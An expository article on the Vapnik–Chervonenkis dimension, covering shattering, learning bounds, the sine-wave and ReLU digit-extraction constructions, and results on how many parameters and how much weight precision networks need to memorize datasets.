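# Why the VC dimension rests on specially chosen datasets, and what critics would measure instead

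## What does the VC dimension measure, and why is one dataset enough?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It belongs to statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to a limited set of examples will also work on new ones. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory behind it from the 1960s on. A family has a large VC dimension if it can label even one large set of points, however contrived, in every possible way. Researchers in deep learning, the field that trains large neural networks, have objected that a measure based on such contrived sets reveals little about how networks behave on real photographs or text.

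### From classifiers to labelings

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. The basic theory uses two labels, 0 and 1. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever swims past. Software reduces each picture to two numbers, the size of the main object and the average brightness, and a classifier labels the object as seabass or not. Each picture is then a point in a square, and the classifier marks off the part that counts as seabass.

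A designer chooses a form of classifier, such as "everything on one side of a straight line", and an algorithm looks for the best classifier of that form rather than searching all possible classifiers. The hypothesis class is the set of all classifiers that the form allows as its parameters vary. For lines, the parameters are the slope and position of the line and the choice of which side gets the label 1. For a neural network, they are the weights, and each setting of the weights gives one member of the class.

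Most hypothesis classes are infinite, so their size is not a useful measure of flexibility. But on a finite dataset, most of the classifiers are indistinguishable. For example, tilting a line slightly without crossing any point leaves every label unchanged. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted the labelings a class can produce on a dataset. A labeling assigns 0 or 1 to every point, so n points have 2^n labelings. A class shatters a dataset if it can produce all of them.

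The number of labelings a class can produce on n points depends on where the points lie. To remove this dependence, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, took the maximum over all datasets of size n. This maximum, as a function of n, is called the growth function. The VC dimension is the largest n at which the growth function equals 2^n, which is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If there is no largest such set, the VC dimension is infinite.

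Their simplest example is the class of rays on the number line, where a classifier gives the label 1 to every number up to some threshold and 0 to every number beyond it. The threshold can fall in n + 1 places among n different points, so the growth function is n + 1. A single point can be labeled both ways, but two points can get only three of their four labelings, because no ray contains the right-hand point without the left-hand one. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

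### Lines in the plane

The standard example is the class of straight lines in the plane, with the label 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Place three points at the corners of a triangle. A line that cuts the triangle separates one corner from the other two. There are three corners to choose from, and either side of the line can be labeled 1, which gives six labelings. A line that misses the triangle gives all three points the same label, which adds two more. These are all 2^3 = 8 possible labelings, so lines shatter these three points.

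If the three points instead lie on a single line, a separating line cannot give the middle point a different label from both of its neighbors. This leaves six of the eight labelings (Bloch, 2020, *Introduction to VC dimension*). Lines therefore shatter some sets of three points but not others. Their VC dimension is still at least 3, because they only need to shatter one such set.

With four points, every possible arrangement has to fail before the number stops at 3, and every one does:

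- If three of the points lie on a line, the middle one again cannot differ from both its neighbors.
- If the four points form a quadrilateral, label one pair of opposite corners 1 and the other pair 0. A line that separated the pairs would leave one diagonal on each side of it, which is impossible because the diagonals cross.
- If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, label it 1 and the corners 0. Any side of a line that holds all three corners holds the whole triangle, including the inner point.

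Lines can produce at most 14 of the 16 labelings of four points. They produce 12 when three of the points are in a row, and 8 when all four are, because a line can only split a row into a left part and a right part. (Bloch's notes incorrectly give 10 for this last case.) The VC dimension of lines in the plane is 3.

In a space of k dimensions, flat boundaries have VC dimension k + 1. To show that the dimension is at least k + 1, Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, uses a single dataset made of the origin and one point at distance 1 along each axis. Each labeling of these points comes from a boundary whose weight on each axis is +1 or −1, matching the label of that axis's point, and whose offset is +1/2 or −1/2, matching the label of the origin. In three-dimensional space the boundaries are planes and the VC dimension is 4, even though, as a University of Toronto lecture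 slide points out, planes cannot shatter four points that all lie in one plane.

Lines have a VC dimension of 3 because they can produce every labeling of some set of three points but of no set of four points. A line can still classify a million points perfectly if the 1s lie on one side and the 0s on the other.

### Some set, every labeling

A class has VC dimension at least d if there is some set of d points such that, for every labeling of those points, some classifier in the class produces that labeling. The order of "some", "every" and "some" matters. Harvey Mudd College's lecture slides *VC Dimension* present the definition as a game. The player places d points, an adversary labels them, and the player must find a classifier in the class that agrees with the labels. The VC dimension is the largest d at which the player can always win.

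The number depends on who chooses the points and labels, and in what order. If the adversary had to announce the labels before the player placed the points, the player could put all the 1s on the left and all the 0s on the right, and would win with lines at every d. If the adversary placed the points as well as labeling them, the player would win with two distinct points but lose with three, because the adversary could put the three in a row and label the middle one differently from the others. The actual definition lies between these, since the player places the points and the adversary then labels them.

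The two halves of a proof therefore differ greatly in difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, draws attention to the word "some" because one shattered configuration establishes a lower bound on the VC dimension, while an upper bound requires an argument that covers every configuration.

The VC dimension of a fixed class is therefore a fixed number, and no choice of data can raise it, although people sometimes say that a clever choice does. Someone who tried lines only on points in a row would find sets of two that lines shatter but no sets of three, and might guess that the VC dimension is 2. Moving one point off the row gives a set of three that lines shatter, which shows that the guess was too low without changing the class.

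Changing the class or the set of allowed inputs can change the VC dimension. If every allowed input lay on one line, the class would become the set of cuts along that line, and its VC dimension would be 2. The adversary in the game above does not choose which inputs are allowed.

### What a finite VC dimension guarantees

The VC dimension matters because of the generalization gap, the difference between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. For one classifier fixed in advance, the gap shrinks as the data grow, by the law of large numbers. But a learning algorithm picks its classifier after processing the data, and tends to pick one that looks good on those data. It is therefore safer to require that training error be close to true error for every classifier in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence.

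Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that the growth function controls it. For a training set of n points and a tolerance ε, with n at least 2/ε², the probability that some classifier in the class has a gap larger than ε is at most

4 · G(2n) · e^(−ε²n/8),

where G is the growth function. The proof replaces the unknown true error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n points. After that replacement only 2n points matter, and on 2n points the class has at most G(2n) different behaviors, even if it contains infinitely many classifiers. Each single behavior is very unlikely to score much better on one half of the points than on the other, and adding up these small probabilities gives the bound.

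Whether the bound is useful then depends on how fast G grows. If G equals 2^(2n), it outweighs the shrinking exponential and the bound is worthless. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a version of which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in the same paper, rules this out for any class with finite VC dimension d. Once n passes d, the growth function is at most (en/d)^d, which is a polynomial in n. For example, a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most 176 of the 1,024 labelings of ten points.

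Sharper versions of the argument give a gap of order √(d/n). *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a gap of at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where the constant is the same for every class and every source of data. It also gives a matching lower bound, so the gap is of this order for the least favorable source.

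Sutherland gives a version with explicit constants, in which the largest gap in the class averages at most √(2d(ln n + 1 − ln d)/n). With 10,000 training examples, the bound is about 0.07, or seven percentage points of error, for lines in the plane, and about 0.81 for a class of VC dimension 1,000. When d equals n, the bound is 1.41, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

### Why the worst set matters

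A single shattered set counts against a class because the guarantee above is distribution-free, meaning that it has to hold for every possible source of data. A class might shatter one strange set of a thousand points and be far more limited elsewhere, but one possible source produces only points from that set.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this as the no-free-lunch theorem. Their proof starts with a class that shatters some set of 2n points. The source draws points uniformly at random from that set, and a learning algorithm receives n labeled draws.

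1. The algorithm has received the labels of at most n different points, so at least half of the set remains unseen.
2. Because the class shatters the set, every labeling of the 2n points matches some classifier in the class perfectly. Any of them could be the truth.
3. Take one unseen point, and pair up the labelings that agree everywhere except at that point. Both members of a pair produce the same training data, so the algorithm makes the same prediction at the point, and the prediction is right for one member and wrong for the other. Averaged over all labelings, its error there is exactly 1/2.
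4. At least half the points are unseen, so the error averaged over all labelings is at least 1/4. Some labeling must be at least as bad as the average.

So for every algorithm, some labeling that a member of the class fits perfectly gives an expected error of at least 1/4. It follows that the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The lower bound on expected error grows with the size of the shattered set. If the class shatters 10n points, the bound is 0.45, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

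The case n = 2 can be checked by hand. Upright rectangles in the plane, which give the label 1 to points inside them, shatter four points placed at the top, bottom, left and right of a diamond. Some rectangle produces each of the 16 possible labelings, so the labels of two points carry no information about the labels of the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." Suppose we draw two examples at random from the four points, with repeats allowed. Each point is missed by both draws with probability (3/4)² = 9/16, so any learner's average error over the 16 labelings is at least half of that, 9/32, or about 28%.

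Together the two halves give the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. A class is learnable if some algorithm can get as close as we like to the best classifier in the class, with probability as close to 1 as we like, using a number of examples that does not depend on the source of the data. A class of two-label classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every n there is a shattered set of 2n points, so no fixed number of examples is enough for all sources.

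Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the uniform convergence result. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected it to Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning and worked out how many examples suffice when some classifier in the class makes no errors. By their formula, 1,686 examples are enough to learn a dividing line in the plane to within 10% error with 95% confidence, whatever distribution the points are drawn from.

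The theorem requires the class to be regular enough for the probabilities in the proof to exist. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) shows that the theorem can fail without this condition, by constructing a class of VC dimension 1 and a learning rule that always fits its training data but still fails to learn. Lines, rectangles and ordinary neural networks all meet the condition, so the exception does not affect the dispute over deep learning.

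The VC dimension does not depend on the source of the data. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, counts this as both an advantage and a drawback, because the resulting bounds apply to every distribution but take no account of the one at hand. Measures such as Rademacher complexity do take it into account. The source in the no-free-lunch proof draws only from points picked because the class shatters them, with labels picked to defeat the algorithm, and a camera in a river is unlikely to produce data that way.

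## How does a specially built dataset push the VC dimension up?

A proof that a class has a large VC dimension needs only a large set of points and a rule that converts any labeling of them into parameter values. In the best-known proofs, the rule encodes the labels in the digits of very precise parameters, and the points are chosen so that one digit determines the classifier's output at each point.

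### A sine wave with one parameter

A class of classifiers can have an infinite VC dimension even with only one parameter. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) gives an example due to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. The inputs are numbers on a line, and the classifier labels x plus if sin(αx) is positive and minus otherwise. The parameter α sets how quickly the wave oscillates.

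Place the points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so that point number i is 10⁻ⁱ. For any labeling, set

α = π(1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over the points labeled minus).

Suppose four points have the labels (+, −, −, +). The second and third labels are minus, so α = π(1 + 100 + 1,000) = 1101π. A sine wave repeats every 2π, so subtracting multiples of 2 from αx/π doesn't change the sine. The sine is positive if the remainder after dividing αx/π by 2 is between 0 and 1, and negative if it is between 1 and 2.

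| Point x | αx/π | Remainder | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110.1 | 0.1 | + |
| 0.01 | 11.01 | 1.01 | − |
| 0.001 | 1.101 | 1.101 | − |
| 0.0001 | 0.1101 | 0.1101 | + |

The recipe works because α/π, written as 01101, has one digit for each point, followed by an extra 1. From the left, the digits belong to points 4, 3, 2 and 1, with 1 for minus and 0 for plus. Multiplying by 10⁻ʲ moves the decimal point j places to the left, which puts the digit of point j in the units place. The digits to its left now stand for tens, hundreds and so on, which are all even, so they add only complete cycles of the wave. A units digit of 0 leaves the point in the positive half of a cycle, and a 1 moves it into the negative half. The digits after the decimal point add at most 0.111…, or 1/9, which is too little to push the point out of its half. The extra 1 keeps this fraction above zero, so no point falls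 exactly where the wave crosses the axis.

This argument works for any number of points, so the class shatters sets of every size and its VC dimension is infinite. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives the general proof, with the points scaled by 2π.

The position of the points still matters. Burges shows that the same class cannot shatter the four points 1, 2, 3 and 4, because it cannot give them the labels (+, +, −, +). Adding 2π to α doesn't change the labels of whole-number points, so only values of α between 0 and 2π need checking. A plus at 1 requires α to be below π, and a plus at 2 then requires it to be below π/2. A minus at 3 requires α to be at least π/3. But then 4α lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the fourth point also gets a minus.

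Sterkenburg therefore goes too far in writing that a sine function can match any finite set of labeled points, although the example does support his conclusion that capacity differs from the number of parameters. Sontag noted in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* (1990) that the class shatters many other sets, so powers of ten are only a convenient choice.

The single parameter α has to be extremely precise. If 20 points are all labeled minus, α/π has 21 digits and the wave completes about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ cycles between 0 and 1. Changing α by one part in 10¹⁹ flips the label of the point at 0.1. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, so it cannot store such an α. Any other way of choosing α also has a limit, because each of the 2^n labelings of n points needs its own value. A 64-bit parameter has at most 2^64 values, so the class could shatter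 at most 64 points.

### Reading binary digits with a neural network

Neural networks can also extract digits, although they do not usually contain sine waves. A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses bit extraction to build ReLU networks that shatter far more points than they have parameters.

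The data points could be the 10,000 cells of a table with 1,000 rows and 10 columns. The network receives each cell as a list of 1,010 numbers. A 1 among the first 1,000 marks the row, a 1 among the last 10 marks the column, and the rest are 0. Each point is a pair of basis vectors.

A labeling fills every cell with a 0 or a 1. Each row's ten labels, written as the digits after a binary point, form a number between 0 and 1. For example, the labels 1011000000 become 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875 in decimal. The resulting 1,000 numbers, one per row, become weights in the first layer, and the network recovers a cell's label in three stages.

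1. A single unit multiplies each of the first 1,000 inputs by the number for its row and adds the results. Only the marked row has an input of 1, so the sum is the number for that row.
2. The next layers extract its digits. The first binary digit is 1 exactly when the number is at least 1/2. Doubling the number and subtracting this digit leaves a number made of the remaining digits, and the network repeats the step. Starting from 0.6875, the first digit is 1 and the remainder is 0.375. The next digits are 0, 1 and 1, with remainders of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.
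3. For each column, a unit adds the column's input to the extracted digit, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. The result is 1 only if both were 1. Adding up the ten results gives the digit in the marked column, which is the label.

The second stage needs a jump at 1/2, but a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions, so it uses a steep ramp instead. Row numbers with ten binary digits are at least 1/1,024 apart, so a ramp 1/4,096 wide fits between two neighboring values, and the network never classifies a number on the slope.

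Every labeling of the table corresponds to some choice of the 1,000 row numbers, so the network shatters all 10,000 points. The general theorem covers n rows and m columns, with r digits extracted at each step. If k is m/r, rounded up, the network has 3 + 5k layers and

2 + n + 4m + k((11 + r)2^r + 2r + 2)

parameters, counting both weights and biases. With r = 1, m = 10 and n = 1,000, this comes to 53 layers and 2 + 1,000 + 40 + 10 × 28 = 1,322 parameters. The network shatters between seven and eight points per parameter.

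Only the 1,000 row numbers depend on the labeling. The other 322 parameters operate the reading mechanism and keep the same values for every labeling. Each row number is a weight with ten binary digits, so together they hold 10,000 digits, one for each label. The network cannot compress the labels, but it can store more labels than it has weights because each row number holds ten of them.

Ordinary computer arithmetic can handle ten binary digits, but larger tables soon exceed its precision. With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the theorem gives a network of 503 layers and 13,202 parameters that shatters a million points, or about 76 per parameter. Each row's number then needs 100 binary digits, while a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds 53.

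The weights are also fragile at any size. In the smaller network, the row numbers 0.0111111111 and 0.1000000000 differ by only 1/1,024 but give opposite labels to all ten points in the row. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, describe a similar trade-off in approximating functions with ReLU networks. The networks can approximate larger classes of functions with relatively few parameters, but numerical methods for choosing those parameters become less stable.

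### How depth and activation functions set the limit

The number of digits that a network can extract depends on its depth. In 1998 Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, read digits one at a time, which showed that networks with W parameters and L layers can have a VC dimension of order WL, meaning WL up to a constant factor. The 2017 construction saves layers by testing which of 2^r equal intervals contains the number, which reveals r digits at once. For the same 10,000 points, its formulas give these sizes:

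| Digits per step | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 1,322 |
| 2 | 28 | 1,332 |
| 5 | 13 | 2,090 |
| 10 | 8 | 22,568 |

Reading two digits at a time nearly halves the depth and adds ten parameters. Reading all ten at once takes 1,024 intervals and 17 times as many parameters. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues choose r, the number of digits read at a time, to suit the number of parameters W and the number of layers L. They obtain networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times WL log(W/L). They also prove that no ReLU network of that size has a VC dimension above a constant times WL log W. The two bounds match, up to a constant, unless the network has almost as many layers as parameters.

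The proof of the upper bound starts with any N inputs. For each input, every ReLU unit is either active or outputs 0. The space of weight settings can be divided into regions in which none of these on-off states changes. Within one region, the network's output on each input is a polynomial in the weights, of degree at most L. A lemma from the 1960s limits both the number of regions and the number of sign combinations that N such polynomials can have. The number of labelings therefore grows only like a power of N, so for large enough N it is less than 2^N.

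The constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds for any particular network. For the network with 1,322 parameters and 132 units, the construction proves that the VC dimension is at least 10,000, while the best explicit upper bound in the 2017 paper, which uses the number of units in place of the number of layers, is about 590,000.

Older networks used threshold units, which output 1 if their input is above some level and 0 otherwise. Their VC dimension is of order W log W, however many layers they have. A threshold unit can test whether a number is at least 1/2, but it outputs only a single digit, so it cannot pass on the remainder that holds the other digits. The difference becomes large in deep networks. With the same 13,202 parameters, units and layers as the larger example above, a threshold network can shatter at most about 231,000 points, while the ReLU network shatters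 a million.

*Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* (Koiran and Sontag, 1995) had already shown that mixing linear and threshold units raises the VC dimension to order W². Networks of purely linear units, which pass on a weighted sum unchanged, only reach order W. The mixed network receives two whole numbers x and y and outputs the xth binary digit of the yth weight in a stored list. The threshold units test each digit, and the linear units carry the remainder. With x and y each running from 1 to 100, the network shatters a grid of 10,000 points using 1,887 weights, and each weight in the list needs 100 binary digits. A ReLU unit can do both jobs, as can any unit whose activation function levels off at two different values and has a nonzero slope somewhere.

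Digit reading cannot give a better lower bound than WL log(W/L). To find the last binary digit of an m-digit number, a network's output has to alternate between 0 and 1 as the number runs through its 2^m possible values. The output of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight segments, and Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues show that the number of segments is at most about (W/L)^L, apart from constant factors inside the bracket. So m can be at most a constant times L log(W/L). This limit doesn't apply to a sine wave, because a single parameter can make it oscillate any number of times.

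*Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 2009) gives a more general version of this limit. If a classifier has d parameters and computes its label in at most t steps, each an arithmetic operation or a comparison, the VC dimension of the class is at most 4d(t + 2). Digit reading comes within a constant factor of this bound, since a program can find any one of t digits in any one of d parameters in about t steps. The bound would fail if the program could compute a sine in a single step, because one parameter and a fixed number of steps could then shatter sets of every size.

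### A smooth curve with a hidden sine wave

A smooth S-shaped activation function can contain a hidden sine wave and give a network infinite VC dimension. Before ReLUs became standard, many networks used the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Sontag showed that networks with a single hidden unit can have infinite VC dimension even when the sigmoid is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. In the chapter *Bounding the VC-Dimension using Geometric Techniques*, Anthony and Bartlett give an example that uses two units in the first layer. Its activation function is smooth, bounded and always increasing, and it curves upward to the left of zero and downward to the right, like the standard sigmoid.

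A function of this kind is

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + c·x³·e^(−x²)·sin x,

where c is a small positive constant. Give one unit the input αx and the other the input −αx, and add their outputs. The two standard sigmoid terms always add up to exactly 1. The two remaining terms are equal, and they add up to 2c(αx)³e^(−(αx)²) sin(αx). When α and x are positive, everything in this expression except the sine is positive. The sum of the two outputs is therefore above 1 exactly when sin(αx) is positive, so a final unit that compares the sum with 1 reproduces the sine classifier and its infinite VC dimension.

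The signal is so small that, with the four points and α = 1101π from the first example, the outputs for the point at 0.1 add up to a number that differs from 1 only after more than 50,000 decimal places. Sontag calls the existence of such sigmoids "only of theoretical interest". The standard sigmoid has no hidden wave, and its VC dimension is finite. Koiran and Sontag put the largest VC dimension of networks with W weights between order W² and order W⁴.

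Anthony and Bartlett also show that replacing this sigmoid with a curve made of finitely many polynomial pieces, within a distance Δ of it everywhere, makes the VC dimension finite and at most of order WL(L + log(WL/Δ)). Each additional decimal place of accuracy raises this bound by the same amount, of order WL, so the bound becomes infinite only if the activation function is exact to infinitely many places.

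## How unusual are the datasets that can be shattered?

Lines and sine waves shatter almost every dataset of the sizes they can handle, although the datasets used to prove shattering, such as powers of ten and tables of basis vectors, look nothing like real data. Whether deep networks do the same depends on how close together the points lie and how precisely the computer stores the weights.

### Some set, almost every set, every set

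In his 1990 paper, Sontag compared three measures of a class. The VC dimension is the largest size at which the class shatters some set. A much stricter measure is the largest size at which it shatters every set. The third, which lies between them, is the largest size at which every set can be turned into one the class shatters by moving its points an arbitrarily small distance. For most classes of interest, this means the class shatters almost every set of that size.

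Lines in the plane can shatter every set of two distinct points and almost every set of three, but no set of four. The only sets of three they can't shatter are those whose points lie on a single line, and three points drawn at random from a square do so with probability zero. The triangle used to prove that lines have VC dimension 3 is therefore an ordinary set of three points.

The gap between shattering every set and shattering almost every set can be wider. A network with one layer of ten threshold units, taking points in the plane as input, shatters every set of 11 points. It can't shatter 12 points in a straight row, because ten thresholds cut the row into at most 11 pieces and alternating labels need 12. Yet by Sontag's bounds, the same network shatters almost every set of 20.

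| Class | Some set | Almost every set | Every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the plane | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ten threshold units, points in the plane | at least 21 | 20 or 21 | 11 |
| Sine wave with one parameter | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The sine wave is the extreme case because it can shatter almost any finite set of points, although *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as matching patterns on "carefully chosen points". To see why, we can give each point x a clock hand that starts at three o'clock and turns counterclockwise through the angle αx as α grows. The point gets a plus whenever its hand is in the upper half of the dial. If the points are rationally independent, which means that no sum of whole-number multiples of them is zero unless every multiplier is zero, the hands come arbitrarily close to every combination of positions as α runs through the real numbers. Every labeling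 therefore occurs for some α.

Numbers drawn at random from an interval are rationally independent with probability 1, so the sine class shatters them whether there are three or a million. *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks* (2010) reports the same for a small sigmoid network that Sontag designed.

The exceptions are regular sets, such as the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their angles are linked, since the second is always twice the first, and the labels (+, +, −, +) never occur. The same labels are impossible for any four points c, 2c, 3c and 4c. The point 0 gets a minus whatever α is, so the every-set value in the table is 0. Rational independence is sufficient for shattering but not necessary. The class shatters the textbook points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which are not rationally independent because 0.1 is ten times 0.01.

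Despite this generality, the sine wave is not a practical way to store labels. With n rationally independent points, each labeling occurs on average over a fraction 1/2^n of the range of α, so finding a given one means searching roughly 2^n periods of the sine.

### A ceiling of about two points per parameter

For many classes, the number of parameters limits the size of the sets that the class shatters generically. Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position'*, proved that if a class is defined by certain analytic functions with n parameters, there are open sets of samples of 2n + 2 points that the class cannot shatter. An open set of samples contains, along with each sample, all those sufficiently close to it, so moving the points very slightly does not let the class shatter them. The almost-every value is therefore at most 2n + 1. Equivalently, such a class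 needs at least (k − 1)/2 parameters to shatter all sets of k points in general position.

The upper bound is not always tight. For lines, which have three parameters, the bound is 7 but the true value is 3. The theorem cannot apply to the sine class, because that class has only one parameter and exceeds the resulting bound of 3 points.

The main version doesn't cover ReLU networks either, because the ReLU has a corner at zero and so isn't analytic there. Sontag's paper also has a slightly weaker result for functions made of analytic pieces, which does cover them. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, restates it for activation functions made of polynomial pieces. If a network has fewer than (N − 1)/2 parameters, then the sets of N points that it shatters are not dense, meaning that some set of N points has no shattered set in its immediate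 neighborhood.

The digit-reading network with 1,322 parameters shatters a table of 10,000 points, but it could shatter almost every set of a given size only up to 2 × 1,322 + 1 = 2,645 points. These results are consistent because the theorem concerns all sets of a given size, and the network shatters only some sets of 10,000 points. A network that shattered every set of 10,000 points would need at least 5,000 parameters.

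The network can also shatter datasets close to the table, because the steep ramps that read the table's digits leave some slack. With slightly different weights, the network still shatters the table after every coordinate of every point has moved by up to three ten-millionths in any direction. The space of 10,000-point sets therefore contains whole regions that the network shatters. Sontag's theorem shows that there are also whole regions it doesn't shatter, but not how large they are or what the datasets in them look like.

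### Any points, if they are far enough apart

Whether a dataset can be shattered depends heavily on how its points are arranged. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, assume only that the N points lie in a ball of fixed size and that every two of them are at least a distance δ apart. They design a network with 12 units per layer and √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, that can produce every labeling of every such set.

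1. The network projects the points onto a line, in a direction that keeps them apart, and stretches the line until neighbors are at least 2 units apart. The whole-number part of a point's position then identifies it.
2. The points fall into consecutive blocks along the line. For the block that contains the input, the network retrieves two very long whole numbers, which its weights encode. One strings together the positions of all points in the block, and the other strings together their labels.
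3. The network reads the positions one after another, compares each with the position of the input, and outputs the label that belongs to the match.

Suppose a block has points at positions 3, 7, 12 and 14 with the labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. Written in binary with four digits each, the positions give 0011 0111 1100 1110, and the labels give 0110. An input at 12.3 has the whole-number part 12, or 1100, which matches the third entry, and the third label is 1.

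In the table of basis vectors, each point encodes its own row and column number, so the weights need to store only the labels. Here the weights also store the points' positions, and the points can lie anywhere.

No ReLU network could do this with far fewer parameters. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most of order W², so shattering even one set of N points requires about √N parameters. Vardi and colleagues conclude that, up to logarithmic factors, memorizing every separated set of N points takes no more parameters than shattering a single set. This is the best evidence against the idea that large VC dimensions depend on highly unusual points.

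The rate omits large constants. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) gives a version with an explicit formula. For 10,000 points with two labels in a disk of radius 1, at least 0.01 apart, the formula at its simplest settings gives a network with 1,969 layers of 22 units each, or about a million weights. A two-layer ReLU network can fit any labeling of any N points in d dimensions with 2N + d parameters, which is 20,002 here. By the same formula, the deep network has fewer parameters than the two-layer one only when there are tens of millions of points.

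### How close is too close?

The saving disappears when points can be very close together. Siegel proves that a ReLU network that shatters every set of N points in the unit ball at least δ apart needs at least N/6 parameters once δ falls below e^(−cN), where c is a constant. Some constant multiple of N parameters always suffices, so for such small δ the number needed grows linearly with N.

The proof uses a fine grid of T evenly spaced points on a line. Each dataset consists of N/2 pairs of neighboring grid points, with the left point of each pair labeled plus and the right point labeled minus. There are roughly T^(N/2) such datasets, and the network has to be able to fit all of them. One setting of the weights can fit only a limited number, because the output of a network of a given size can change sign only so many times along a line. The number of labelings of the whole grid that a network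 with P parameters can produce grows only like T^P. If the grid is fine enough, all other factors become negligible, and P has to be of the same order as N.

Siegel's result is consistent with the √N construction because the construction has to store positions, and each halving of δ adds one binary digit to every position. If δ shrinks like a power of 1/N, each position needs a number of digits proportional to log N, which has little effect on the parameter count. If δ is e^(−N), each position needs a number of digits proportional to N, and the construction requires more parameters than the plain two-layer network. Sontag's 1997 theorem is also consistent with Siegel's result. If two points in a set nearly touch, no nearby set is δ-separated, so a network can shatter every δ-separated set and still fail on an open set of others.

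Yang and Yang cover the range between the two results. The table gives the order of magnitude, without constant factors, for two labels and a fixed number of input dimensions.

| Smallest distance between points | Parameters necessary | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed power of 1/N | √N | √(N log N) |
| e^(−√N) | √N | N^(3/4) |
| e^(−N) | N | N |

A gap remains between the two bounds in the middle row. Yang and Yang also note that the reduction in parameters is possible only when the labels come from a finite list. If the labels can be arbitrary real numbers, the network needs on the order of N parameters no matter how far apart the points are.

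Real data sit near the top of this table. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, so two different images differ by at least 1 somewhere. When the images are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, any two different ones are at least 1/14,200 apart. For 50,000 such images, the distance in Siegel's theorem would start with more than 20,000 zeros after the decimal point if c were 1. However, no function can fit two identical images that have different labels.

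### What the precision of the weights allows

If separated points are easy to shatter, the limit on how many a network can shatter comes from its weights. The counting argument that limits a 64-bit sine parameter to 64 points applies to any network. W weights of b bits each have at most 2^(bW) settings, so the network can shatter at most bW points. Vardi and colleagues also let the connections between units vary, and prove a bound of order Wb + W log W.

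To shatter a million points with 1,000 weights, a network therefore needs weights of at least 1,000 binary digits on average. The larger of the two digit-reading networks shatters a million points with 13,202 parameters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, those parameters would hold only 844,928 binary digits in total, so a network of that size could not shatter any set of a million points, however its weights were chosen.

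The √N construction has the same limit. For the 10,000 points in a disk, each stored position takes 38 bits, so a block of 27 points takes a 1,026-bit integer. Vardi and colleagues show that a network with so few parameters needs this much precision, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that with B-bit weights, about N/B parameters are enough to memorize N separated points, for any B up to √N. At a fixed precision such as 32 or 64 bits, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N.

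*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies networks that must correctly label a small ball around each point as well as the point itself. One of its constructions still uses only about d + √N parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions, but the weights again need about √N digits.

The objection to the large VC dimensions of deep networks applies more to the weights used in the proofs than to the points. The points are less peculiar than they look, but the weights are more precise than any that a computer normally stores. Such weights exist, but training might never find them.

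### Most labelings instead of all

Shattering is a strict requirement in another way, since a class fails it by missing a single labeling. For linear classifiers, Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 exactly how many labelings are missing. If a linear classifier has d parameters, counting the offset, and the n points are in general position, the number of labelings is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

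where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Every labeling of the existing points extends to the new point with at least one label. It extends with both labels if some boundary that produces it passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one parameter, so the count for n + 1 points and d parameters is the count for n points and d parameters plus the count for n points and d − 1 parameters.

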